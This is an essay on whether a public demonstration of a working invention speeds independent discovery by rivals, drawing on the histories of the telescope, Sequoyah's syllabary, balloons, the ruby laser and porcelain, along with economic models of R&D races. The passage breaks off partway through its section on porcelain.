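# Does releasing a working system accelerate independent discovery by others?

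## What a working system tells a rival

A public demonstration that something works gives people who thought it impossible, or had never thought about it, reason to believe that there is at least one way to make it, and some of them will start looking for that way. Anthropologists studying writing systems and economists studying patents have asked whether such people succeed sooner than they would have without the demonstration, and by how much. The question is hard to answer because the demonstration is rarely the only possible explanation for a rival's success. Customers take the new device apart, its makers publish or gossip, and some rivals were close to succeeding before they heard anything.

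An early dispute on this point concerns the telescope. Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle maker from the Dutch town of Middelburg, showed a spyglass to Count Maurits of Nassau in The Hague at the end of September 1608. A printed newsletter described the event, and *The origins of the telescope* (van Helden, Dupré and colleagues, 2010) traces a copy of the newsletter to Venice by November. There it reached Paolo Sarpi, the Republic's chief theologian and a close friend of Galileo Galilei, who taught mathematics at Padua. Galileo built a spyglass in the summer of 1609. On 24 August he presented an instrument that magnified eight or nine times to the Venetian Senate, which made his professorship permanent and doubled his salary.

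The Jesuit Orazio Grassi, writing as Lothario Sarsi, later called the telescope Galileo's "foster child". In *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo replied and addressed an objection he expected from his critics, that it is no small help to know a goal is achievable. He answered that news of the telescope had given him the will to apply his mind to the matter, and that he might never have thought about it otherwise, but that the news had not helped him find the method. He also claimed that solving a stated problem takes more ingenuity than hitting on something nobody has asked for, since an accidental discovery can owe much to luck. Galileo said that Lipperhey had happened to look through two lenses at once.

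He then reasoned that the device needed either one glass or more than one. A single glass must be convex, concave or flat on both sides. Flat glass changes nothing, a concave lens makes things look smaller, and a convex lens enlarges them but blurs them, so one glass is not enough. In a pair, a flat glass still adds nothing. That left a convex lens combined with a concave one, which he tried, and it worked. For anyone who still believed that certainty about the goal is a great help, he pointed to historical reports that Archytas made a flying dove and Archimedes made a mirror that lit fires at great distances. He challenged Sarsi to work out how to make those machines from the reports.

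The dove and the mirror are poor evidence because the stories were many centuries old, and quite possibly nobody ever built either device. If nobody did, a reader's failure to reproduce them shows nothing about the value of a true report. Even if the stories were true, they would show only that knowing a device is possible is not enough to build it. The objection was that this knowledge helps, which could still be right. An ancient tale of a burning mirror also gives no hint that the means are easy to obtain, whereas a report that a spectacle maker had built a spyglass suggested that the contents of a spectacle shop might be enough.

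Galileo's remark about the will was a defense of his credit, and for that purpose it makes sense to separate wanting to solve a problem from solving it. But he seems not to have noticed that the remark also concedes that the news affected his timing. If he might never have thought about the matter without the news, then the news is part of the reason he had a telescope in August 1609 instead of years later or never.

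Galileo's argument by elimination also has a gap. Ruling out candidates one by one yields a conclusion only if one of them must be right. Galileo had learned from The Hague that some arrangement of glasses brings distant things close. Without that premise, he would have ruled out the single lens and the flat glass and been left with an untried pair of lenses and no particular reason to expect it to work. He ends by saying that the "received opinion that the goal was a real one" did not help him at all, but his argument depends on it.

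Galileo's list of candidates is also incomplete. Two convex lenses make a telescope too, with an inverted image, as Johannes Kepler explained in 1611. *The invention of the telescope*, a short history of the instrument, adds that such a pair produces no obvious effect unless the eyepiece is at exactly the right distance, so Galileo could easily have tried it and seen nothing. His list omits mirrors, although Italian scholars, including Sarpi and Galileo himself, had been looking to concave mirrors for such a device. He had settled on lenses before he began eliminating candidates, and he does not explain why.

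Mario Biagioli, a historian who wrote a chapter for van Helden and colleagues, has a likely explanation. On 21 July 1609 Sarpi wrote to a correspondent in Paris that a spyglass had arrived in Italy, and he assessed its workmanship and military use in terms that suggest he had tried it. Galileo's account books and the intervals he gives in *The Assayer* indicate that he was in Venice at about that time. Biagioli infers that Galileo heard a detailed description from Sarpi, and perhaps saw the instrument, just before the night in Padua when he says he solved the problem. No document shows that Galileo handled the foreign spyglass, but the inference is supported by the fact that Sarpi had received the newsletter some eight months earlier and, as far as the letters show, neither man had built anything since. (Galileo's own account of 1610 implies that he first heard in about May 1609, which Biagioli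 finds remarkably late for a friend of Sarpi's.) Stories of marvellous optical devices were common, and Sarpi wanted confirmation before he took another one seriously. On this reading, the news had little effect until a working instrument confirmed it.

### What a release can pass on

Galileo's case, like most later ones, mixes several kinds of information. A demonstration conveys at least *feasibility news*, the information that the thing can be done. Girolamo Sirtori, who wrote an early book on the telescope in 1612, thought this had been enough for many people. In a passage that van Helden and colleagues reprint, he says that any ingenious person who heard of the telescope began trying to make one without a model.

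People who see a working system, or read a good description of it, also learn its *visible properties*, such as its size, parts and performance. These narrow the search. In October 1608, officials in Zeeland warned The Hague that people would try to duplicate the instrument once they knew that the art existed, and all the more once they had seen the shape of the tube and guessed from it at the use of lenses.

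Someone who examined a spyglass could work out much of its design. Giambattista della Porta, a Neapolitan scholar, examined one in August 1609 and described it in a letter as a tube with a convex lens at the far end and a smaller sliding tube with a concave lens, about 36 centimetres long in total. In a telescope of this type, the length *L* equals the sum of the two focal lengths, *F* + *f* (with *f* negative for the concave lens), and the magnification *M* is *F* divided by *f*, ignoring the sign. Van Helden and colleagues calculate that if the instrument magnified four times, *F* must have been 48 centimetres and *f* minus 12, and a spectacle maker would have had such lenses in stock. Length and magnification, which anyone could observe, therefore determine both lenses. A rival in 1609 did not have the equations, but he could try pairs of lenses until one matched.

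Della Porta's sketch also seems to show a small hole at the front, about a centimetre wide. This detail mattered because spectacle makers of the time shaped only the middle of a lens accurately. *The invention of the telescope* credits the breakthrough to someone in Middelburg who covered the rest of the lens. Earlier owners of two-lens devices had seen enlarged but fuzzy images, and the Italian poet Raffaello Gualterotti put his aside as "a feeble thing". Someone who had heard only of two lenses in a tube could have built a device like his and given up.

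A working system can also give rivals *evidence of demand*. The States General, the Dutch national assembly, paid Lipperhey 900 guilders for three instruments, enough for him to buy his neighbour's house. A craftsman who already believed such an instrument could be made might not have tried to make one until somebody paid that much.

*Artefact access* is the ability to use, inspect or copy the thing itself. The Spanish commander Ambrogio Spinola saw Lipperhey's spyglass in The Hague and had at least two built in Brussels by about March 1609. By April, shops in Paris were selling spyglasses, probably copied from Dutch examples. Biagioli argues in *Replication or Monopoly* that Galileo's chief worry in 1610 was how easily others could repeat his observations and go on to make new ones, and that he withheld access to slow them down.

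The last channel is *method disclosure*, the publication of how something was done, as in a paper, a patent or source code. The Dutch authorities tried to close this channel by ordering Lipperhey not to teach his art to anyone, but the order did little good while the other channels stayed open. By December a French-speaking engineer from Maurits's army had reproduced the instrument, and the French ambassador told his king that imitating it was not very difficult.

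A rival makes an *independent discovery* if it reaches the result without the first maker's method or artefact, even if it has heard that the result is possible. The Paris copies were not independent by that rule. Galileo's first spyglass is a doubtful case because its independence depends on what Sarpi told or showed him in July.

### Ideas that travel without instructions

In *Stimulus Diffusion* (1940), the American anthropologist A. L. Kroeber named the process in which a culture takes little more than the idea of a thing from elsewhere and works out its own way to make it. His examples included Europeans' reinvention of Chinese porcelain and the Cherokee syllabary, a set of written signs that each stand for a syllable, which a Cherokee named Sequoyah completed in about 1821.

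Sequoyah could not read English, but he knew that white settlers could record speech as marks on paper and read it back, and he set out to do the same for Cherokee. According to Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), he first tried pictures, which were too laborious, and then a sign for each word, but after inventing thousands of signs he still needed more. Eventually he noticed that Cherokee words are built from a small set of syllables, which he could write with 85 signs. He took some of the shapes from an English spelling book but gave them his own values, so the letter D stands for the vowel *a*. He ended with a syllabary, whereas English has an alphabet, which is good evidence that he had not copied the method. The idea of writing gave him a reason to persist, but the work still took him about a decade.

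Diamond uses the case to contrast "blueprint copying" with "idea diffusion". In blueprint copying, the borrower has a detailed design and reproduces or modifies it. In idea diffusion, the borrower receives little beyond the basic idea and has to reinvent the details, and the result may not resemble the original. Diamond treats these as two ends of a range, and Galileo belongs somewhere in the middle. Kroeber had already seen that idea diffusion is hard to study because a borrower who takes no details leaves few traces of having borrowed, and a historian may be unable to tell the result from an invention made in isolation.

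In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogues ways in which true information can cause harm. He notes that showing something to be possible, such as a nuclear bomb, sometimes gives others valuable information and makes a successful replication more likely. Specific data such as a weapon's blueprint can create a risk, but so can a general idea, because a suitably prepared developer can work out the details. Bostrom calls this an *idea hazard*. An *attention hazard* can arise even when the idea is already public, because an adversary has to search among many possible means of doing harm, and pointing to a promising one shortens the search. Trying to conceal an idea can have the same effect, since an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom does not estimate how much a demonstration raises the chance of replication, and he says he is not trying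 to determine how common or serious such harms are.

Of these two hazards, attention fits the telescope better, because the idea had already been in print for decades. The Italian scholar Girolamo Fracastoro wrote in 1538 that a person who looks through two eyeglasses, one over the other, sees everything larger and closer. Della Porta's own book of 1589 said that anyone who knew how to fit a concave and a convex lens together would see both near and far things enlarged and clear. When a real spyglass reached him twenty years later, he dismissed it as a hoax taken from his own writings. Lipperhey's demonstration could not teach Della Porta the principle, but it persuaded a great many people across Europe to spend time and money on it, a shift of effort that later sections call *redirection*.

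### Acceleration and lag

How quickly a rival follows a demonstration is a poor guide to how much the demonstration helped. The *lag* is the time between the first success and the rival's. The *acceleration* is how much earlier the rival succeeds than it would have without the demonstration. Suppose a rival succeeds seven months after the first maker. If it would have succeeded then anyway, the acceleration is zero. If it would otherwise have succeeded at thirteen months, the acceleration is six months. Historians can often establish the lag, but calculating the acceleration also requires knowing when the rival would have succeeded without the demonstration, which nobody ever observes.

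The lag between a release and a rival's version does not show how much the release accelerated the rival. Within two weeks of Lipperhey's demonstration of the telescope, Jacob Metius of Alkmaar and an unnamed young man in Middelburg both claimed that they could make one too. If they had built their instruments before they heard of his, the acceleration was zero. If they built them after hearing of it, the acceleration may have been years. Sequoyah finished his syllabary some five thousand years after the Sumerians began to write, yet the acceleration was probably large. People have invented writing from nothing only a handful of times, so a Cherokee inventor who had never heard of it would most likely not have produced a script in that century or the next.

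Sequoyah's case is unusual because the long record of societies without writing gives some idea of *C*. In other cases, a convincing test would have to construct it, preferably by comparing rivals who heard the news with similar rivals who did not, or who heard it later for reasons unrelated to their skill. The test would need dated records of what each rival was already working on and exactly what they learned, because studying a rival who has handled the device shows little about the effect of hearing only that it works. It would also have to account for causes that affect everyone at once. For example, lens polishing improved greatly during the sixteenth century, and better lenses could have led several makers to build telescopes at about the same time without any news passing between them. The sample should also include people who heard the news and got nowhere, and people who pursued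 false reports. Such a comparison is probably impossible for the telescope, because the newsletter went to the major cities of Europe in diplomatic pouches, and few capable lens makers can have gone long without hearing of it.

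## How news of success changes the decision to search

Even without a comparison group, economists can work out which rivals should respond to news that a project is feasible and which should carry on as before. They use models of a firm deciding whether to spend money on a project that may be impossible.

The simplest version needs four quantities. A rival gives probability *p* that the project is feasible. If it is feasible, the rival has a *hazard rate* of *h*, which is its chance of success per year, given that success has not yet come. Searching costs *c* a year, and success brings a single prize worth *V*. A little more searching therefore earns *p* × *h* × *V* a year on average, and a simple rule is to search while

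*p* · *h* · *V* > *c*

and to stop otherwise. Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, impose a condition of the same form to make sure that the two firms in their model start searching at all.

Failed search lowers *p*, the probability that the project is feasible. Search is certain to fail if the project is impossible, but *t* years of it fail with probability e^(−*ht*) if the project is feasible. By Bayes' rule, *t* years of failure therefore multiply the odds of feasibility, *p*/(1 − *p*), by e^(−*ht*). A rival's success raises *p* to 1 at once, provided that the searcher believes the report and that whatever one firm can do, another can do too. Sarpi did not treat the newsletter about the spyglass as proof of that kind, and apparently had it for months before he took it seriously.

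### A doubter and a believer

Suppose *h* is 0.5, so anyone working on a feasible project succeeds after two years on average. Let *V* be 4 and *c* be 1. Under the rule, searching is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.5.

A doubtful firm that puts *p* at 0.2 expects to earn 0.4 a year at a cost of 1, so it stays out. When another firm demonstrates a working system, the doubtful firm's expected earnings rise to 2 a year, so it enters and expects to succeed two years later. Suppose that without the news it would have entered in year 3 anyway, perhaps because equipment had become cheaper, and persisted until it succeeded. It would then have expected success in year 5, so the news brings its expected success forward by three years. If it would never have entered without the news, its success is due entirely to the demonstration.

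A believer who puts *p* at 0.8 is already searching, so it has no reason to change course on the day of the demonstration. Without the news, though, its odds that the project is feasible would have fallen with each year of failure, from 4 to 1 at the start to even after about 2.8 years (the logarithm of 4, divided by 0.5), and it would then have quit. A feasible project has a one in four chance of remaining unsolved for that long. The news therefore makes no difference to three believers in four, but it keeps the fourth from abandoning something that works. Someone who looked only for a change of behaviour in the weeks after the demonstration would miss this effect.

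The doubter and the believer both succeed, on average, two years after the demonstration, even though it brings the doubter's success forward by three years and usually doesn't change when the believer succeeds. The doubter may be at least as well informed as the believer. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.8 that the system is possible drops to 0.2 after seeing five and a half years of failed attempts, their own or other people's.

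The channels described in the telescope case affect different parts of this model. Feasibility news changes *p*, evidence of demand changes *V*, and method disclosure and artefact access raise *h*. Doubling *h* cuts the expected wait from two years to one for everybody, including rivals who were already convinced the project could succeed. If these rivals speed up sharply after a demonstration, they have probably learned something about how it was done. A rival without the means has a low *h*. At *h* = 0.1, its expected earnings are only 0.4 a year even when it is certain the project can succeed, so feasibility news alone will not lead it to start searching.

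So far the prize has stayed the same after another firm's success. Suppose instead that coming second cuts it to 1.6, because the first firm has a patent or has already signed up the customers. Even at *p* = 1, a follower then expects to earn only 0.8 a year, so nobody keeps searching. In general, the news raises a rival's expected earnings only if the fraction of the prize still available is greater than the rival's original *p*. Here 40 per cent is left, so the doubter's expected earnings double from 0.4 to 0.8, while the believer's halve from 1.6 to 0.8. The doubter was not searching before the demonstration, but the believer was and now stops.

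The rule also ignores the value of learning by trying. With a single prize this does no harm, because success ends the search and failure only makes the prospects worse. It matters when a first success opens the way to others. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study that case with a model named after a slot machine with two levers. A player can pull a safe lever that yields a known income *s*, or a risky one that is either good or worthless. A good one pays out at random times, averaging *g* a year for as long as the player uses it, and the first payout proves that it is good. A short-sighted player would try the risky lever only while *p* is above *s*/*g*. Keller and colleagues show that a lone player who looks ahead should continue down to

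*p*\* = *μs* / [(*μ* + 1)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*],

where *μ* is the discount rate divided by the hazard rate.

To match the earlier example, let *s* be 1 and let a good lever yield 4 every two years on average, so that *g* is 2. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, *p*\* is about 0.08, far below the short-sighted cut-off of 0.5. The doubter at 0.2 would already be searching, and would continue for about two years before giving up. The simple rule therefore overstates how many capable people are kept from searching by doubt when a first success leads to years of further income.

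### Learning from other people's attempts

Keller and colleagues mainly study what happens when several players can watch one another. In one of their examples, oil companies must each decide how much effort to put into an unexplored site and how much into an old one. Once any company makes a big find at the new site, they all move there. One company's find does not reduce what the others can earn there, so each would like somebody else to pay for the test drilling.

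In the symmetric equilibrium, where all players follow the same strategy, they stop searching at the same belief as a lone player would, so the total amount of searching is the same however many players there are. With the numbers above and a starting belief of 0.2 that the site is good, two self-interested firms do about 2.0 firm-years of searching between them before they give up, whereas two cooperating firms would do 3.3. If the site is good, the self-interested firms discover this 64 per cent of the time and the cooperating firms 81 per cent.

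Such free riding makes it harder to interpret a rush of entrants after a demonstration. Some of them may have had the means all along but waited for someone else to take the risk, and they might eventually have started without the demonstration. Keller and colleagues also describe equilibria in which players take turns searching, so a waiting firm would start if the current pioneer kept failing for long enough. For such a firm, the acceleration may be much smaller than the sudden change in its behaviour suggests.

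Other people's failures are informative too. In Song and Zhao's model, if two firms would both announce any success, their joint silence shrinks the odds that the thing is possible by e^(−2*ht*) instead of e^(−*ht*). A firm that starts out 80% confident and can see one equally capable rival failing alongside it would reach even odds after 1.4 years instead of 2.8. In Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, free entry draws in so many firms that an instant without a discovery convinces them all that the thing is impossible, and the race ends immediately. Real firms do not watch each other that closely. Still, a crowded field that has failed in public may be more discouraged than a small one, and a demonstration would then have more pessimism to correct.

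In all these models, a single success removes all doubt. Real demonstrations are often less conclusive, which may give a pioneer a reason to search for longer than it would alone. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, give two conditions for this "encouragement effect", which Bolton and Harris first described in 1999. The pioneer's extra work must make others more likely to return to the problem, and their work on it must be useful to the pioneer. The second condition fails after a conclusive success, because the pioneer has nothing left to learn from others.

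### When the first success takes the prize

Two companies pursuing the same patent differ from the oil companies because each loses if the other wins. Early models of patent races assumed that the invention could be made, so a rival's progress could only be bad news. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's hazard rate of discovery depends on the total time it has spent on research. If two firms would both lose money by staying in until a discovery, an arbitrarily small head start keeps the follower out. Neither firm can vary its pace, so the follower cannot catch up.

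The result is fragile. Fudenberg and colleagues themselves find that competition returns if a follower can leapfrog the leader. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003), Doraszelski finds conditions under which the firm that is behind works to catch up. The result also depends on the size of the prize for coming second. In the main example in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm's share of the prize depends on how its technology compares with its rivals', so a firm that is behind can still earn something.

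Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, made the difficulty of the project uncertain in these races. His firms do not know the true hazard rate, so they have mixed reactions when a rival completes an intermediate stage. The rival's lead lowers their own chance of winning, but its success also suggests that the project is easier than they had thought. Choi sums up this second reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?" Hussain explains that a follower that would have slowed down or dropped out in the older models may speed up instead.

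A rough calculation, which is not Choi's, shows when the encouragement from a rival's success outweighs the disadvantage of falling behind. Suppose two equally fast firms are racing to finish a project with two equally hard stages, and the only doubt is whether the first stage can be done. If *p* is the probability that it can, each firm starts with a *p*/2 chance of winning. Once one firm completes the first stage, the other has to finish two stages before the leader finishes one, and its chance of doing so is 1/4. The news therefore raises the follower's chance of winning if *p* was below one half and lowers it if *p* was above one half.

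Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, show that as time passes without a success, firms grow more pessimistic, cut their spending and may leave the race. Adding competitors tends to make each firm work harder at any given level of optimism, but it also changes how quickly firms become pessimistic, so more competitors do not always mean more research.

Hussain's own model drops the fixed running cost that gives firms a reason to quit outright, so it has no entry threshold, but news of success still helps doubtful firms far more than confident ones. A firm's research effort equals *p* times the effort it would make if it were certain of success. Suppose that a firm certain of success would have a steady hazard rate of 0.5 per year, and that the prize is still open after the demonstration. A firm with *p* = 0.2 would have been working at a rate of 0.1, which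 means an expected wait of at least ten years, and the news cuts that to two. For a firm with *p* = 0.8, the news cuts the expected wait from at least two and a half years to two.

All this assumes that the rival hears about the success. A successful firm has a reason to say nothing, because the news may bring a competitor into the race or keep it there. Choi suggests his model may explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations. Song and Zhao analyze when a firm benefits from hiding a success in a two-stage race. A firm that solves the first stage can announce its solution and collect a reward, but its competitor then learns the solution too, and both start on the second stage. In equilibrium, a firm announces a solution it finds early, hides one it finds later, and quits if it has found nothing after long enough.

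A successful firm hides its success late in the race because its competitor is then close to giving up, and an announcement would keep that competitor searching. This severely limits Choi's effect, since the firm keeps quiet after a long run of failure by its competitor, when news of success would do most to change the competitor's mind. Song and Zhao's announcement reveals the method as well as the fact of success. But a firm that could prove its success without revealing the method would have much the same reason to keep quiet, because the proof alone might persuade a wavering competitor to continue.

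A firm that doesn't announce its results can still reveal information through its actions. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), players see one another's efforts but not the results, so a player that keeps experimenting may have already succeeded or may just be trying again. A player can therefore experiment to look successful, hoping that others will join in and produce results it can learn from. This may lead to more experimentation than is worthwhile, whereas free riding alone would lead to too little. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) points out that if efforts are hidden too, a company can fall behind without noticing and keep spending on a race it has little chance of winning.

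### Several possible routes

A single *p* also doesn't capture that there is usually more than one way to attempt something. People who learn only that it can be done become more confident that some approach works, but don't learn which one. In *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*, Chatterjee and Evans (2004) model a similar situation, in which two firms repeatedly choose which of two projects to invest in. Exactly one project contains the prize, and each firm can see the other's past choices. The firms divide their efforts efficiently if the projects differ only in how likely they are to be the right one. If the projects also differ in other ways, such as cost, there may be too much duplication or too little.

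In the worked example, if a demonstration has made it certain that one of three equally plausible routes leads to success, a rival that divides its time equally among them needs six years on average, at an expected cost of 6, to win a prize worth 4. The rival should stay out, even though it knows that success is possible. If a glimpse of the device rules out two of the routes, the expected cost falls to 2 and the search becomes worthwhile. The officials in Zeeland had a similar worry when they warned that people who had seen the tube would guess that it used lenses.

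Firms seldom say which routes have failed. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that start on a risky line of research and can switch to a safer, less valuable one. A firm has to patent or publish a success, which makes it public, but a firm that hits a dead end switches without telling anyone. The other firm may then spend years on work its competitor already knows is useless. Akcigit and Liu give the example of drug research, where companies try similar compounds and abandon them because they are toxic or ineffective.

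There is a less obvious cost too. A firm that has seen no announcement begins to suspect that its competitor has found a dead end and moved on. If it starts with belief *μ* that the risky line is good, and the competitor gets an answer of either kind at rate *λ*, then after *t* years of silence its belief is

*μ* / [1 + (1 − *μ*)*λt*].

With *μ* at 0.5 and an answer every two years on average, four years of silence lower belief to 0.25. In equilibrium, the less productive of the two firms eventually leaves the risky line, sometimes when the line is good and the competitor has found nothing yet. A public success would correct the mistake, but in this model the firm that succeeds also takes the prize, so the other firm turns to the safer line.

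### What to expect from the cases

These models suggest that a demonstration should accelerate others most when doubt was their main obstacle, they already have the skill and equipment, and they can profit from coming second. The clearest sign would be that capable people who had ignored the problem, or abandoned it after repeated failures, start working on it soon after the news and reach the result without seeing the method. The effect should be larger when the news narrows the possible approaches, though some of the gain then comes from what people learned about the device.

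News of success should have little effect on rivals who were already convinced that a working system was possible. Most would have succeeded at the same time anyway, and the news helps the few who would otherwise have given up too soon. It should also have little effect on rivals who lacked the means. They may announce programmes and hire people, but they will not produce a working system until they acquire the missing skill or equipment.

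News of a success can discourage search when the first to succeed takes most of the prize. Confident rivals who were already at work have the most to lose, and some of them will stop or move to another problem. One industry can contain rivals of all these kinds, and their reactions may partly cancel out. In drug discovery, *Racing To Invest?* found that firms' research spending was only weakly correlated after accounting for shocks common to all of them. This could mean that firms ignore each other, or that some speed up while others withdraw.

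## Inventions rebuilt from a report: balloons, lasers, porcelain and reusable rockets

Doubt that a balloon could fly was almost the only thing holding back Jacques Charles, who gave public lectures on experimental physics in Paris. In early June 1783 the brothers Joseph and Étienne Montgolfier, from a papermaking family in Annonay, in the south of France, sent up a large hot-air balloon. Charles's hydrogen balloon rose from the Champ de Mars in Paris twelve weeks later, on 27 August.

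The first reports to reach Paris were vague about what the Montgolfiers had put in their balloon. Many educated readers assumed it was hydrogen, then called "inflammable air", which they knew was lighter than ordinary air. But according to Today in Science History's *Charles' and Robert's Balloon*, the first suggestion was to copy the Montgolfiers' process, and Charles proposed hydrogen instead. He therefore either rejected the brothers' method or wrongly believed they had used hydrogen. Since he did not get his method from them in either case, his balloon was an independent discovery by the rule that excluded the Paris spyglasses.

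The ingredients of the hydrogen balloon were not new. Henry Cavendish had described hydrogen in 1766, and in 1782 Tiberius Cavallo, an Italian natural philosopher living in London, had tried to make small containers of it fly. Bladders were too heavy and paper leaked, so he succeeded only with soap bubbles. Charles worked with the Robert brothers, who varnished thin silk with dissolved rubber to make it light and reasonably gas-tight. Their balloon was about 13 feet across and held about 33 cubic metres. That much pure hydrogen can lift about 36 kilograms, including the fabric, while the same volume of air heated to 100 °C would lift about 8. The team made the gas by pouring dilute sulphuric acid on iron filings. Even without leaks, they would have needed at least 75 kilograms of iron and 130 of acid. They began filling the balloon four days before the flight.

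The news from Annonay led Barthélemy Faujas de Saint-Fond to open a public subscription to fund a repeat of the experiment. The demonstration therefore brought Charles money as well as confidence, and it is impossible to say which mattered more.

The ingredients had been available for years, but nobody had combined them successfully until news arrived that a balloon had flown. For a single case, this is about as strong as evidence can be that the news made a difference. Still, the news may have brought the invention forward by only a few years, since Cavallo was already working on the problem and varnished silk was a natural thing to try after paper. Charles could also have learned more than the first reports contained, because Étienne Montgolfier came to Paris that summer to prepare his own demonstration.

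Charles and the younger Robert went up in a much larger hydrogen balloon on 1 December, according to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*. Two men had made the first free flight in a Montgolfier balloon ten days earlier. Nobody could have designed, built and filled a passenger balloon in that time, so Charles must have been preparing before he knew that anyone would survive such a flight. Later balloonists had much more information than he did. Faujas published a book before the end of the year, and a plate from it, reproduced in the Royal Society's *Filling a balloon with hydrogen gas*, shows the gas passing from a barrel into the balloon.

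### The ruby laser

By 1960 few physicists in the field doubted that a laser was possible. Charles Townes of Columbia University and Arthur Schawlow of AT&T's Bell Labs had published the design principles in December 1958. A builder had to excite the atoms of a material until more of them were in a high-energy state than in a lower one, and put the material between two mirrors so that light bouncing between them would grow stronger. Nobody yet knew which material to use or how to excite it.

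Several laboratories were spending heavily on trying to build a laser. Bromberg (1988), in *The Birth of the Laser*, describes programmes at Bell Labs, Columbia and IBM, and at TRG, a defence contractor with about 100 employees. TRG asked the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency for $300,000 and received $999,000.

Schawlow had ruled out pink ruby at a conference in September 1959. Its laser light comes from atoms falling to their lowest energy state, where nearly all of them normally are, so a laser has to lift about half of them out of that state before it can amplify light. One measurement also suggested that ruby turned only about 1 per cent of the light it absorbed into useful light. Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories in California distrusted this figure, and his own measurements put the efficiency close to 100 per cent (Hecht, *The Discovery of the Laser*). Most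 groups wanted a continuous beam, for which ruby still looked marginal. Maiman settled for pulses, put a small ruby inside a photographer's coiled flashlamp, and had a working laser on 16 May 1960.

Hughes announced its ruby laser at a press conference on 7 July, before any scientific paper had appeared. According to Hecht, TRG had its own ruby laser within three weeks. Bell Labs confirmed laser action in ruby on 1 August, 25 days after the press conference, and Columbia had a ruby laser by early September.

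In *Bell Labs and the ruby laser*, Nelson, Collins and Kaiser (2010) recall that the manager in charge of their laboratory's laser projects called a meeting in response to the news. Ali Javan, who was building a gas laser, said firmly that he did not believe the claim, but Schawlow was willing to believe it. The meeting ended without a decision. Donald Nelson thought the reports were too sketchy to judge, and told his supervisor he wanted to drop everything else and build a ruby laser to see whether it worked.

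That afternoon he ordered a large coiled flashlamp like the one in the *New York Times* photograph and a power supply that could charge a 400-microfarad bank of capacitors to 4,000 volts, enough to store about 3,200 joules for each flash. Most of the other things he needed were close at hand. The spectroscopy group had a pink ruby rod, a technician ground its ends parallel with a hand-held jig, and Schawlow had the spectrograph that separated laser light from the glare of the lamp. The flash shredded the silver coating on the team's first reflector, a problem no press report could have helped them solve, and they replaced the reflector with packed magnesium oxide powder.

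The Bell team copied a photograph of the wrong laser. Hecht (2010), in *Short history of laser development*, reports that the photographer had insisted on posing Maiman with a larger laser than the one that had produced the announced result. That first laser had a stubby ruby about a centimetre long in a smaller lamp. The Bell team's laser nevertheless worked well, with a sharp threshold and a narrow beam that Maiman had not yet reported. The mistake did little harm because the design did not depend on one lamp size. Maiman had bought lamps in three sizes and calculated that any of them would work.

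The press reports revealed that the material was pink ruby and that a flashlamp had excited it. Besides showing that a laser was feasible, these facts identified one route among many, which the best-known expert on ruby had told his colleagues to ignore. Isaac Abella, then a graduate student at Columbia, heard of the laser when a reporter telephoned for comment. According to Hecht, Abella refused to believe ruby could have done it until the reporter mentioned the flashlamp. The mirrors, the rod shape and the theory came from the 1958 paper and the laboratories' own work.

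Bell Labs also received other information, though it is unclear when. Maiman sent Schawlow a preprint, but Nelson and colleagues say that Maiman's first papers gave too little detail to reproduce his results. Hecht (2010), in *More light on ruby laser's history*, adds that Amnon Yariv, another Bell physicist, visited Maiman soon after the press conference and told his manager that Maiman had made the world's first laser. If that visit came before August, Nelson's group may have had more encouragement than its members remember. The lamp order, however, seems to have been based on the newspaper alone.

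### How much sooner the laser laboratories succeeded

Some laboratories kept working on other laser designs after Maiman's announcement, and the dates when those designs first worked give a rough idea of what would have happened without him. Javan had settled on a gas laser long before the announcement, and he and two colleagues got it working at Bell Labs in mid-December 1960. Unless the ruby laser news sped up their work, Bell Labs would have had a laser by then anyway, so the news brought its first laser forward by at most four and a half months.

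Columbia may have gained much more. In *More light on ruby laser's history*, Abella (2010) writes that he and another student had spent two years trying to make a laser from potassium and then caesium vapour, and had measured only some amplification. When the news came he thought, "There goes my PhD thesis." Townes called him the next day and gave him an open account to make a ruby laser, which worked about two months later. The caesium laser never worked at Columbia. A team that included Gordon Gould, who had begun the laser work at TRG, reported laser action in caesium in 1962, so without the news Abella might have waited another year or two, or longer, for a working laser. This estimate is rough because most researchers dropped such vapours after 1960 and might have solved the problem sooner if they had continued.

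Bell Labs followed faster than Columbia but probably gained less from the news. It was quick because it already had the ruby and was a few months from completing a competing laser.

IBM's work falls somewhere in between. Peter Sorokin and Mirek Stevenson had already chosen calcium fluoride crystals, doped with uranium or samarium, and had them cut into rectangular blocks that would trap light by reflection. After Maiman's result, they ordered rods with silvered ends and bought flashlamps. Their uranium laser ran in late November and the samarium one in early December. They chose their own material but adopted Maiman's way of exciting it, so on a strict reading their lasers were not independent discoveries either.

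A false report helped prompt the announcement. In June a visiting scientist at Columbia gave an overly optimistic talk about the caesium laser, and a Hughes employee in the audience warned his managers that Columbia was about to succeed. The managers were worried about losing the race and scheduled the press conference soon afterwards, though in Hecht's judgment Columbia was not at all close.

### Porcelain

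The Bell physicists needed less than a month to build a laser, though the newspaper photograph they had showed the wrong device. European potters took more than three centuries to match Chinese porcelain, even though they had actual pieces to study. Porcelain had reached Europe by the fourteenth century, and Dutch ships brought in millions of pieces in the seventeenth. Anyone with enough money could buy a bowl and break it open to examine the material. Doubt about feasibility never held the potters back, because they could see that porcelain had already been made.

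Chinese potters made porcelain from kaolin, a white clay that keeps its shape at very high temperatures, and a crushed rock that melts in the kiln. The melted rock fills the gaps between the clay particles and turns to glass as it cools, which makes the pot hard, white and translucent. The mixture has to reach roughly 1,300 °C, well above the temperature European potters used for ordinary glazed earthenware. None of this is visible in a finished bowl. Porcelain is translucent like glass, so some European imitators mixed ground glass or its ingredients into pale clay. Others believed that porcelain came from crushed shells or from material that had lain underground for generations.

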